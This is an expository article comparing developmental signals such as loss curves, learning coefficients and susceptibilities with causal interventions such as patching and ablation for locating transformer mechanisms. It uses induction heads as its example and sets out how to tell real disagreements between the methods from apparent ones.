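# Choosing ground truth when developmental signals and causal interventions disagree about a neural network's mechanisms

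## Two ways of finding mechanisms, and why a reference is needed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Training produces the computation inside a language model without anyone writing it by hand, so researchers have to find out afterwards which parts of the network do what.

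Researchers have two families of methods for finding a network's mechanisms. In causal interventions, they change a value inside the trained network and record what happens to its output. Developmental signals measure how the network's errors respond to training and to changes in the data. The two kinds of method sometimes identify the same parts of the network. When they don't, researchers need a criterion for which answer is right, and there is no settled view on what it should be.

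### Prediction, loss and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely each one is to come next. To score a prediction, researchers look at the token that did come next and compute its loss,

ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x, w),

where x is the text so far, y is the actual next token and w stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token to which it gave one chance in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. "The loss" of a model, without further qualification, is the average over a large body of text.

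Training lowers that average in many small steps, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A researcher can run one sentence through a series of checkpoints to see when in training the model became able to predict it.

### Components and circuits

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. At every token position a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at one position as

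h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h(l) is the shared state after layer l (the field's name for it is the residual stream), a(l) is what the attention part of the layer adds and f(l) is what its MLP adds. MLP is short for multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is what moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and although the usual formula stacks their outputs and multiplies the stack by one matrix, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals letting each head act alone and adding up the results.

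Because the final state is the original token vector plus one term per head and per MLP, a researcher can remove one term and see what changes. But removing an early term also changes later terms, because a head in the second layer reads a state to which the first layer has already added.

A component is a part of the network that researchers treat as a unit, usually one attention head or one MLP layer. They can study it in two ways. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on developmental signals, defines a component as a subset of the weights. In a causal intervention, researchers instead change the component's activation, the numbers it outputs for a particular input.

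Claiming that a component carries out a computation means claiming more than that its output is large or correlates with something in the text. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi with four conditions: a mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself (not, for instance, how text is sampled from it), refer to real entities inside the model, trace a continuous causal chain from cause to behaviour, and yield predictions that could fail. A full claim about a head would therefore include what the head reads, what it does with that input and which later component uses the result. The mechanism is the whole computation that produces a given behaviour, described by its parts and what they pass to each other. A circuit is the set of components and connections that a researcher believes carries out that computation.

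### The running example: induction

Rai and colleagues illustrate a circuit with the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", in which the name Dursley is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The model should predict "urs" next. General statistics of English help little, since many things can follow a "D", but the model can use the earlier part of the text, where "urs" followed "D". Predicting B after a sequence of the form A B … A is called induction.

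A transformer with no attention layers cannot do it. Such a model has only the current token to go on, and the best it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues found that the heads responsible for induction develop only in models with at least two attention layers, and the reason is that the job takes two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "urs" now holds a record that "D" came just before.
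2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "D" searches for a position whose record matches "D". It finds "urs" and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

The two heads and the connection between them form the induction circuit. Experiments require a definition that a computer can check, so Baker and colleagues use a sequence u v … u v in which v follows u at most 5% of the time in general. The threshold excludes pairs like "Barack Obama", which the model could complete without using the earlier occurrence.

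In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the circuit as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model, but say the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models that also have MLPs. The example is unusually clean, which suits an introduction, but we should not expect most behaviours to have such simple mechanisms.

### Patching and ablation

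Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain head is the induction head for the Dursley text. Activation patching tests the suspicion as follows.

1. Run the model on the original text and note how strongly it predicts "urs" at the end.
2. Run it on a second text in which the first "D" is some other token, so that the final "D" has nothing to match. Save the suspected head's output at the final position.
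3. Run the original text again. When the computation reaches that head, put the saved output in place of the head's own, and let everything after it proceed as usual.
4. Note again how strongly the model predicts "urs", and compare.

If the probability of "urs" was 0.60 in the first run and 0.05 in the patched one (the numbers are invented), then swapping this one activation cost the model most of its prediction. Barez and colleagues write the effect as a difference,

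s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x, with S replaced)),

where f is the model, x the input, S the component or components under test and M whatever measure of the output the researcher has chosen. M is often the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer.

Ablation is the same procedure with a cruder replacement that doesn't require a second text. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average output, which removes what the component contributes on this particular input. The choice of replacement value also affects the results.

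Both procedures also work on whole circuits. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits in practice are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all together, and typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. An intervention therefore seldom identifies every part involved.

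### Developmental signals

Developmental signals are computed from losses, without swapping activations. The simplest is the per-token loss curve, which tracks the loss on one token in one context across checkpoints. A sudden drop marks when the model learned to predict that token. Induction leaves a similar trace in a score from 2022, described by Barez and colleagues, which subtracts the loss at the 50th token of a context from the loss at the 500th to isolate how much the model gains from having more text. The score changes abruptly during the same short stretch of training in which induction heads form, while the average loss over all text shows only a small bump. Researchers compute other signals by slightly varying the weights of a single checkpoint. Learning coefficients measure how tightly the loss constrains a component's weights, and susceptibilities measure how a component's loss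 responds to a small shift in the data.

### Why the results need something to answer to

Developmental signals and causal interventions agree about induction in small attention-only models, so there is no need to choose between them. Ablation experiments support a causal role for the induction heads, and the heads appear during training when the loss on long contexts improves.

Baker and colleagues studied a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads, and no MLPs. Susceptibilities separated the induction circuit from the other heads, as one would hope, but token by token they correlated only very weakly with the change in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues list this among their sanity checks and count it in the method's favour, because it means that the new measurement does not merely repeat an old one. That reading is fair if there are already grounds to think that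 susceptibilities track mechanisms, but otherwise the near-zero correlation could be a warning that one of the two measurements is missing the mechanism. Computing the correlation more precisely would not show which reading is right.

The separation of the induction circuit supplies some of the grounds. But the circuits that Baker and colleagues call known were identified in earlier interpretability papers, with methods that also needed checking at some point. The checking has to start from some answer against which a method's answer is marked right or wrong, and that answer is usually called "ground truth".

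### Three things "ground truth" could mean

In one sense, ground truth is a fact about the network. Either this head matches "D" against earlier positions and copies what it finds or it does not, whatever any method reports. The requirement in *Evaluating Explanations* that explanations refer to real entities within the model concerns ground truth in this sense. Such facts are hard to establish, even though anyone with the weights can recompute every number in the network. The weights do not come with the shorter description, in which the arithmetic of sixteen heads becomes "this head finds the earlier match", and researchers can disagree about that description while agreeing on every number. Everyone may want a fact of this kind, but it cannot serve directly as an answer key.

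"Ground truth" can also mean the result of an agreed test procedure. Barez and colleagues use the phrase this way in their proposal for evaluating interpretability methods. The method first assigns an importance score to each component. The evaluator then intervenes to measure "the corresponding ground-truth intervention effects", the quantity s(S, x) above, and checks how well the scores match them. The effect of a replacement is a fact about the network, and the agreement is to judge claims about importance by that fact.

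The remaining sense is a known answer in a built example. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark of 84 semi-synthetic (partly constructed) circuits with 163 annotations of individual components, against which an automated explainer's descriptions can be compared. They also applied their explainer to an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way, and concluded that reliable validation is still the main obstacle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an unsolved question whether the field can set up benchmarks on real-world tasks "where the ground truth is known". Those two requirements are hard to meet together, since the usual way to know the answer is to have built the example.

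One can also try to evaluate methods without a known ground truth. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes whether different methods converge on equivalent results from whether any of them recovers the true factors, and suggests that convergence is arguably the more tractable question.

### Three positions

Each of the three positions on what to do when the methods disagree builds on one of these options. Few authors hold any of these positions in the strict form given here. For example, Barez and colleagues call intervention effects ground truth within one part of their five-part framework, but they write that no part suffices alone.

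The first position uses patching, the agreed test, as its reference. On this view, a component's role in a network is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the component's activation under an accepted procedure. A developmental signal that points to a different component is therefore mistaken about the mechanism.

Some people accept only planted mechanisms as ground truth, meaning mechanisms that somebody built into a model on purpose. They judge a method by whether it recovers the planted mechanism, because only in such models is the answer known independently of the methods being tested. On this view, when patching and a developmental signal disagree about an ordinarily trained model, neither result is grounds for rejecting the other.

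The convergence position uses no reference answer and favors no method. On this view, a claim about a mechanism becomes more trustworthy as methods that work differently, and could fail differently, support it. Disagreement between methods is a reason to hold the claim less firmly and to look for the cause, without presuming that either side is right.

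## What developmental signals measure

A language model's average loss falls fairly smoothly over training, but the loss on a single token often stays high for a long time, drops within a short stretch and then levels off. Per-token loss curves show these drops, and computing them requires only a set of checkpoints and some text.

### Per-token loss curves

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used losses on single tokens to study how induction heads form. They took 10,000 random tokens, each from a different text, and recorded the loss on every token at dozens of checkpoints of several models, which gave a list of 10,000 losses for each checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce each list to two numbers and plot each training run as a path in two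 dimensions.

In models with more than one layer, the path turns sharply after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads form during this period, and the reduction in loss from a longer context grows from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The path of the one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads, has no such turn.

This analysis groups checkpoints, so by itself it does not identify the tokens behind the turn. To find them, Olsson and colleagues went through the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. The loss on "leys", the last piece of "The Dursleys", fell during the window because the name had already occurred. But the loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now wrongly predicted it again.

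Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this at a much larger scale and fitted a curve to each token. Their main run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, and they released the loss trajectories of one million tokens. The fitted curve is

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(k(a − τ))],

where a is the point in training and σ is the S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Well before the time τ the loss sits at ℓ_post + Δ, and well after it at ℓ_post. So τ is the token's learning time, Δ the size of the drop and k its sharpness. The fit also allows a negative Δ, for tokens on which the model gets worse.

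Tokens differ mainly in when the drop comes. When Wang, Yang and colleagues shifted the curves so that all learning times coincided, the drops looked nearly the same. For each of seven kinds of text, including web pages, mathematics and code, the median drop was within 5% of the overall median, and the average shape of the drop had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 to the overall average (1 means the same shape up to scale).

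### Why tokens that fall together need not share a mechanism

If the losses on two tokens drop at the same moment, the model has not necessarily just acquired one mechanism that predicts both. The findings on learning times give several reasons why.

Learning time tracks a token's general difficulty. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that models learn rare tokens later than frequent ones, and code and explicit reasoning later than books and web text. They also found that tokens requiring a long context are learned late, measuring the required context as the shortest one that recovers 90% of the model's full predictive performance. A rare surname and a closing bracket in a program could therefore be about equally hard, and their losses could drop together, though different heads predict them. A million tokens in one training run must include many such coincidences.

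The timing is also similar when training restarts from a different random seed, which suggests that it depends mostly on the token and the data, and much less on how a particular network divides up the computation.

The paper's appendix also contains a simple model of token difficulty, in which a token's learning time is roughly the latest learning time among all the regularities needed to predict it:

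τ(token) ≈ max τ(r), over the regularities r that the token requires.

If this is right, a drop happens when the network learns the last regularity it needs to predict a token. Two tokens might rely on the same five regularities and still drop at different times because one of them also needs a sixth. Tokens that share no regularities might drop together because the network learned the last one for each in the same week of training.

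There may also be an earlier common cause. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility about their own evidence, suggesting that the sharp turn might happen when the model learns to make heads in different layers work together, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. Induction heads would then appear at the same time as the improvement without being responsible for all of it.

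Tokens whose losses change differently can also share a mechanism. The same induction mechanism plausibly moved the losses on "Leys" and "Potter" in opposite directions, so grouping tokens by similar loss curves would have separated them.

A sudden drop in a loss curve is good evidence that the model acquired something then, and it narrows down the checkpoints to examine. But the loss is computed from the whole network's output, so the curve does not show which component changed. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not look for circuits, and their explanation of the smooth average loss does not require any.

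### The local learning coefficient

Researchers have to vary a component's weights to connect losses to it, as they do when they estimate the local learning coefficient. This measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to single attention heads.

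Take the trained weights w* and a small tolerance t. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the loss at w*. Then halve the tolerance. Fewer settings qualify, so the volume shrinks, and the coefficient counts how many times it halves, in the limit of very small t:

λ(w*) = −lim log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], as t → 0.

In a model with a single weight, if the loss rises as w² around zero, the acceptable interval has a width proportional to √t. t must be halved twice to halve the width, so λ = 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, it is flatter near zero and λ = 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. With many weights, a low coefficient means that there are many ways to change them without raising the loss much. Each halving of the volume is one bit, which is why Wang, Hoogland and colleagues describe the coefficient as the information needed to specify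 weights that achieve a certain relative improvement in the loss.

The local learning coefficient can be refined in two ways. The weight-refined coefficient lets only one component's weights vary and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The data-refined coefficient computes the loss on a different kind of text from the training text. The two refinements can be combined. For example, the two induction heads in a two-layer model have nearly identical coefficients at the end of training when the loss is computed on the general mix of text. When the loss is computed on code from GitHub, one head has a clearly higher coefficient, so code constrains that head's weights more.

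Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. The estimate uses random draws of weights near w* instead:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · [average loss over the draws − loss at w*].

The draws come from a probability distribution that favours weights with low loss and weights close to w*. nβ sets how strongly the distribution penalises high loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights toward w*. In the one-weight example, ignoring the pull from γ, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for the w² valley and 1/(4nβ) for the w⁴ valley. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

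Researchers obtain the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step, the sampler computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text, moves the weights slightly downhill and slightly back toward w*, and adds random noise. The noise keeps the weights moving around the region, and the researcher records the loss along the way. To measure a single head, researchers let only that head's weights move.

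The coefficient measures how much information a component's weights hold, but not what they compute. A low value does not mean that a head is unimportant. In the model's second layer, heads that store many common token sequences tend to have high coefficients, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, tend to have low ones. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore rely on the whole curve over training, and write that they could not have grouped the heads with confidence without seeing how the coefficients evolved.

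### Per-token susceptibility

The term susceptibility comes from physics, where the magnetic susceptibility of a material is the response of its magnetisation to a weak external field. Baker and colleagues use the term for the response of a component's loss to a small change in the data.

Suppose a researcher mixes a small share h of other data into the training text. This slightly changes the loss of every weight setting. SGLD draws from a distribution that depends on the loss, so averages over the draws change too. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of some quantity φ changes with h, divided by nβ.

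One would expect to need a new set of draws for every change in the data, but a short calculation removes the need. The probability of a weight setting w contains the factor exp(−nβ L_h(w)), where L_h is the loss on the mixed data. Differentiating with respect to h brings down −nβ times the difference between the loss on the added data and the loss on the original data. Probabilities must still add up to one, and that requirement subtracts the average of the same term. What remains is −nβ times a covariance, and the division cancels nβ. When the added data consists of a single token y in a single context x, the result is

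χ = −Cov(φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)).

Ordinary draws around the existing checkpoint are enough to estimate it. The formula has two factors:

- φ_C(w) is the component loss change, L(w) − L(w*), where only the weights of component C differ from their trained values. Its average over the draws, multiplied by nβ, is the weight-refined learning coefficient. A susceptibility is therefore closely related to the rate at which that coefficient changes as the data shifts.
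- ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) is the relative token loss, which compares the loss on this token with the mean loss over all text, at the same weights.

The covariance is positive when the two tend to be high in the same draws, and the minus sign then makes χ negative.

### A worked example

Suppose three draws of one head's weights give these values (the numbers are invented):

| Draw | Component loss change | Relative loss of token A | Relative loss of token B |
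|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The component loss change averages 0.2, so its deviations from the mean are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Token A's relative loss averages 0.1 and has the same three deviations. The products are 0.01, 0 and 0.01, and token A's susceptibility is the negative of their average, about −0.0067. Token B has the same deviations in reverse order, so its susceptibility is about +0.0067. The two tokens have the same average relative loss, and their susceptibilities differ only because the values occur in a different order.

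The example simplifies one step, because Baker and colleagues take the average relative loss from a second set of draws, in which all the network's weights move. If token A averaged 0.15 in that set instead of 0.1, its susceptibility would be +0.0033. The sign of a susceptibility close to zero is therefore weak evidence.

### Standardization and the sign

Before interpreting signs, Baker and colleagues arrange the susceptibilities in a response matrix, with one row per token in its context and one column per head. They then standardize each column, which includes subtracting its mean. The formula for χ splits into −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy) + Cov(φ_C, L). The second term is the same for every token, so subtracting the column mean removes it. If a column contained only tokens A and B, its mean would be zero and neither sign would change.

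A negative standardized value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, as expected if the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues read this as expression. They read a positive value as suppression, meaning that the head makes another continuation more probable or simply lowers the probability of this one.

"Suppression" is too strong a word for what a positive susceptibility shows. Adding the component loss change back to token B's relative loss gives 0.3 in every draw, so token B's own loss does not change when the head's weights change. Its susceptibility is positive only because the average token's loss rises while token B's stays the same. A positive value can arise because the head works against the token, or because the token depends on the head less than most tokens do. Baker and colleagues also looked for a link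 to neurons that earlier work had classed as promoting or suppressing tokens by their direct effect on the output, and found no simple relation.

Susceptibilities depend on context, as a measure of mechanisms should. For one first-layer head, the token "to" has a positive susceptibility in English sentences from scientific papers and a negative one when it is part of a LaTeX command in a formula.

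### From a response matrix to groups of tokens

Each row of the response matrix lists one token's susceptibilities, one for each head. Tokens with similar rows get similar responses from the heads, and researchers have used two methods to find such tokens.

Baker and colleagues applied PCA to 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, separately for each layer. Each principal component is a weighted combination of heads, and every token has a score on it. To interpret a component, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many fit each of six predefined patterns, including word starts, closing brackets and induction patterns.

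The first component accounts for about 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and all heads have similar weights in it. Word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns tend to lie on its positive side, and word starts and spaces on its negative side. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. Another possible explanation is that some tokens are easier to disturb than others, whichever head one perturbs. The second component separates induction patterns from word endings, and the induction circuit from the other heads, but accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. It can still be informative despite its small share, because a response common to all heads cannot distinguish between them. However, the part of the signal that distinguishes heads is small compared with the part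 they share.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, remove the shared part before they look for groups. They computed 780,000 rows for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, standardized the columns and then subtracted each row's own mean. After that they proceeded as follows:

1. They connected each token to its nearest neighbours in the space of susceptibilities, which produces a large graph.
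2. They searched the graph for sets of tokens with low conductance. Conductance is roughly the share of a set's connections that lead out of it, so a low value means that the tokens are linked mostly to one another.

This produced 510 clusters. Some contain a single token in a single role, such as the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions. Others group different tokens that play a similar role, such as "thus" and "therefore". The asterisk appears in separate clusters as a multiplication sign and as a formatting mark.

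Gordon and colleagues give a reason to expect these groups to reflect the model's internals. They decompose the statistics of text into modes, which are basic patterns linking contexts to continuations. A token's susceptibility is then a sum over pairs of context and continuation patterns. Each term multiplies how strongly the pair accounts for the token by how strongly the model responds to the pair. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore lie close together. The converse is weaker, because tokens that differ only in a pattern to which the model does not respond will also lie close together. The modes of real text are unknown, so the match between clusters and modes remains a hypothesis. A cluster is evidence that the model treats certain tokens alike, but it does not describe the computation.

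### One checkpoint or many

A susceptibility describes how the loss behaves around the weights at one checkpoint, so it becomes a developmental signal only when researchers repeat the measurement over training. Baker and colleagues computed per-token susceptibilities at a single checkpoint near the end of training (step 49,900). They followed susceptibilities to whole datasets, such as legal text or code, across 29 checkpoints.

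The per-token and dataset susceptibilities should agree, because a dataset's susceptibility is the average over its tokens, scaled by the share of new data in the mix. With a share of 0.1, the per-token averages should be ten times as large as the dataset values. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96, so the estimator is at least consistent with itself. Gordon and colleagues also report from earlier work that susceptibilities to particular patterns start small and grow quickly as the model develops.

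Repeating the measurement is expensive. Measuring all the heads at a single checkpoint of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters cost Baker and colleagues around $5,000.

### Limits of the sampler

The accuracy of estimated learning coefficients and susceptibilities depends on the quality of the samples used to compute them. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality the main limitation of their method and say that the effect of the sampler's settings "remains poorly understood". These settings, which include the step size, the pull toward w* and the penalty on high loss, together determine how far from the trained weights the sampler explores.

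The draws are also correlated because each one starts from the previous one, so 100 draws contain less information than 100 independent ones. For the per-token values, Baker and colleagues averaged over four separate chains of 100 draws, which they say only partly solves the problem. They also warn against reading much into the relative size of susceptibilities to different changes in the data, because the scale of a change is arbitrary.

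The theory behind the learning coefficient also assumes that the checkpoint w* is a local minimum of the loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say that there is no clear way to check this in practice and that it is unlikely to hold during training. If the sampler finds lower losses nearby, the estimate can be negative, although a true coefficient cannot. There is also no known correct value for a transformer against which to check the estimate. They do not guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they have reason to believe that the order is right, so that a head with a higher estimate has a higher coefficient. The assumption is least plausible early in training, when the loss is still falling fast, and a developmental curve needs those checkpoints.

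## When different answers are a real disagreement

Two measurements conflict only if they answer the same question. If a learning coefficient ranks an attention head first and an ablation experiment ranks it last, neither method is necessarily wrong. The results may differ because researchers measured different quantities, used different inputs, sampled badly, or created an effect by intervening. Researchers can resolve such differences by measuring more carefully or stating more exactly what each result means. They need a ground truth only when the two methods give opposite answers to the same question.

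### Different quantities

Take a component and multiply its output by 1 + g. At g = 0 nothing changes, and at g = −1 the component contributes nothing. Let K(g) be the resulting change in the model's predictions, which is zero if every next-token probability stays the same and grows as the probabilities move away from their original values. (The usual choice for K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Suppose three components have these curves:

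- A: K = g²/2
- B: K = 8g⁴
- C: K = 4g²(1 + g)²

Methods that make small changes to the weights are sensitive to the curvature of K at g = 0, meaning its second derivative there. The curvature is 1 for A. It is 0 for B, whose second derivative is 96g², and 8 for C, which expands to 4g² + 8g³ + 4g⁴. Ablation with zeros instead measures K at g = −1.

| Component | Curvature at g = 0 | K at g = −0.1 | K at g = −0.5 | K at g = −1 |
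|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.5 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 0.0324 | 0.25 | 0 |

Ranking the components by curvature gives C, A, B, and ranking them by full removal gives the reverse, B, A, C. Both rankings are correct about the network. Halving the output gives a third order, B, C, A.

A real component could produce a curve like B's if later layers only require its output to exceed some level, so that small changes don't matter but removing the component does severe damage. A curve like C's could arise if a backup component takes over when C is removed but stays inactive when C is only weakened.

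In practice the gap between the measurements is wider than in the table, because a component's weights can move in many directions besides the one that scales its output. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows that for small changes the estimated learning coefficient is proportional to the sum of the curvatures over all these directions. An exact learning coefficient differs from this estimate because it ignores steepness. In one of the paper's examples, a model outputs a bell curve of width 1 centred at sθ, where the trained value of θ is 1. The learning coefficient of θ is 1/2 whatever s is, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10.

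Two causal interventions can differ in the same way. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares patching and ablation in an idealised model that adds its components' contributions into a single score and decides by the score's sign. Suppose two components each contribute 1 on one text and −0.5 on another, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching one component from the first text into the second changes the score from −1 to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating that component on the second text changes the score to −0.5, which doesn't change the decision. Patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while ablation measures its contribution on one. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other, so "this component decides the answer" can be true in one sense and false in the other.

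### Different inputs

Researchers usually estimate developmental signals on a broad sample of training text and run interventions on prompts selected for one behaviour. Even per-token susceptibilities depend partly on broad text, because one of their two factors, the component loss change, is an average over all text. A head that contributes a lot to predicting ordinary prose and a little to induction could therefore look very different in a susceptibility measurement than in a patching experiment on repeated sequences.

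Ji and colleagues give a small example of how the choice of text changes an intervention's result. A component adds to the shared state one amount that depends only on the position in the text and another that depends on the context. In a set of artificial strings, the context-dependent amount is zero everywhere, so replacing the component's output with its average at each position changes nothing, and the component appears to do nothing. On richer text, the same replacement deletes the context-dependent amount and damages the predictions.

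They found something similar when they tested Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on matching closing brackets to opening ones. Replacing the outputs of all eight first-layer heads with their averages at each position shrank the gap between the model's scores for the correct bracket and an incorrect one by 3.9% on artificial bracket strings and by 12.8% on natural text. The natural-text sample was small, with 187 scored positions, but both figures could still be correct.

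### Sampling error

A sampler can return a wrong value for the quantity it is meant to estimate, partly by chance. A susceptibility close to zero can change sign between sets of draws, and an average patching effect over a few dozen prompts can shift when someone adds more prompts.

Systematic error is more serious. The theory behind learning coefficients concerns weights close to the trained ones, and Ji and colleagues checked how far SGLD moves them. With the reference software's standard settings and the smaller of two step sizes, the weights ended a median of about three times their typical magnitude away from where they started. None of the 48 sampling chains ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, and most of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. A stronger pull toward the trained weights kept the chains in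 that region, but only when it was so strong that the loss hardly influenced the draws.

If an estimate like this contradicts an ablation result, we can't infer anything about the component from the contradiction. It also doesn't mean the ablation result is correct, because the ablation may have its own problems.

### Effects that the intervention creates

Even a correctly performed intervention with no sampling error can mislead, because it measures an altered network and researchers want to know about the unaltered one. Khemais describes the Hydra effect, in which later layers change their behaviour after a component is ablated and partly make up for the loss, so the measured damage is smaller than the component's contribution to the intact network. Baker and colleagues mention a doubt about whether "repair" is the right word for what the later layers do, because an ablated model works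 on internal states unlike those it normally has. Interventions can also overstate a component's contribution, since a patch can produce an effect through a route that the network does not normally use.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change an ablation's result. When Ji and colleagues replaced the eight first-layer heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages, the loss on artificial strings rose from 3.9% of the gap to half of it. They conclude that much of what these heads contribute survives averaging. That constant contribution might carry information about position that the task needs, or the later layers might malfunction without an input they have always received. The ablation score alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

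### True conflicts

The two methods truly conflict when one supports a claim about the network and the other supports its denial. They agree about the second layer of a small model that Baker and colleagues studied. Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to place heads 6 and 7 in the induction circuit and the other six, heads 0 to 5, outside it. Ablation fits this division, since Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had earlier found that ablating heads 0 to 5 mainly damaged the model's prediction of common token sequences.

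Suppose the ablations had instead shown that removing head 3 destroys the model's ability to continue repeated sequences, and that removing heads 6 and 7, separately or together, has no effect, on the same texts and with several replacement values. Susceptibilities would then support the claim that heads 6 and 7 do the copying and head 3 does not, while ablation would count against it, and the two conclusions about how the network performs induction could not both be right.

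Baker and colleagues report a near-zero correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects, but this is not a real disagreement. One network can easily have both sets of values, and both methods support the same division of the heads, which is the claim that matters here.

### Sorting an observed disagreement

In practice nobody knows in advance which kind of disagreement they have. The following procedure removes the innocent explanations one at a time.

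1. **Match the inputs, the component and the output measure.** Both methods should use the same texts and score the same positions. If one method varies all of a head's weights, the other should intervene on the head's whole output. The output measure matters more than one might expect. An intervention that raises the scores of all closing brackets equally leaves the gap between right and wrong brackets unchanged, but it makes the model more likely to close a bracket at all. When Ji and colleagues restricted their estimates to the relative probabilities of the closing brackets, the median estimate fell to 68% of its previous size on artificial strings and to less than 0.1% on natural text.

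2. **Shrink the intervention.** Instead of replacing an activation completely, move it a fraction ε of the way toward the replacement value, and repeat with smaller fractions. Once K falls in proportion to ε², the intervention is small enough to compare with a curvature. For A, B and C, this step removes the disagreement: at g = −0.1 the order is already C, A, B. It also keeps the network closer to its normal states, although even a small change can point in an unusual direction.

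3. **Repeat the sampler.** Use new chains and different settings, and check that the ranking of components holds. Ji and colleagues halved and doubled the distance their sampler explores for 18 components, and the rankings barely changed. Repetition only reveals errors that vary between runs, and several chains can all leave the relevant region together. It is therefore also necessary to check the model's predictions at the sampled weights. They required, among other things, that accuracy change by no more than two percentage points. On the intervention side, the equivalent is to repeat the experiment with new prompts and other replacement values.

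4. **See what remains.** Write down what each result implies about the network and ask whether a single network could produce both. If it could, the methods are still measuring different things. If it could not, the conflict is real.

Ji and colleagues carried out most of these steps on Pythia-1B. On artificial brackets, learning coefficients and ablation ranked the components fairly similarly. On natural text the agreement was weak, and it stayed weak when they shrank the intervention from full strength to 1%, so the size of the intervention was not the cause. They attribute the weak agreement to direction, because an ablation moves a component's output in one direction while the learning coefficient adds up the effects of many. Agreement on natural text improved a good deal when they changed the units for measuring weight changes, which alters how much each direction counts. This fits their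 explanation, but the new units also changed the size of the perturbations, so it isn't a clean test. Either way, the same network can produce both rankings, so the difference between them is not a real disagreement.

### The objection that no conflict would be left

This procedure may seem able to explain away any disagreement, because no two methods are identical and a defender of either one can always point to a further difference. In the extreme case, each method is treated as measuring only its own quantity, such as susceptibilities or patching effects, and no result can count against it.

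The objection fails because naming a difference does not by itself explain a disagreement. The explanation must also predict something that could turn out to be false. If the size of the intervention is responsible, the disagreement should disappear as the intervention shrinks, but on natural text it did not. If the direction is responsible, curvature measured along the path of the ablation should follow the ablation effect more closely than total curvature over all directions does, and Ji and colleagues found this on artificial brackets.

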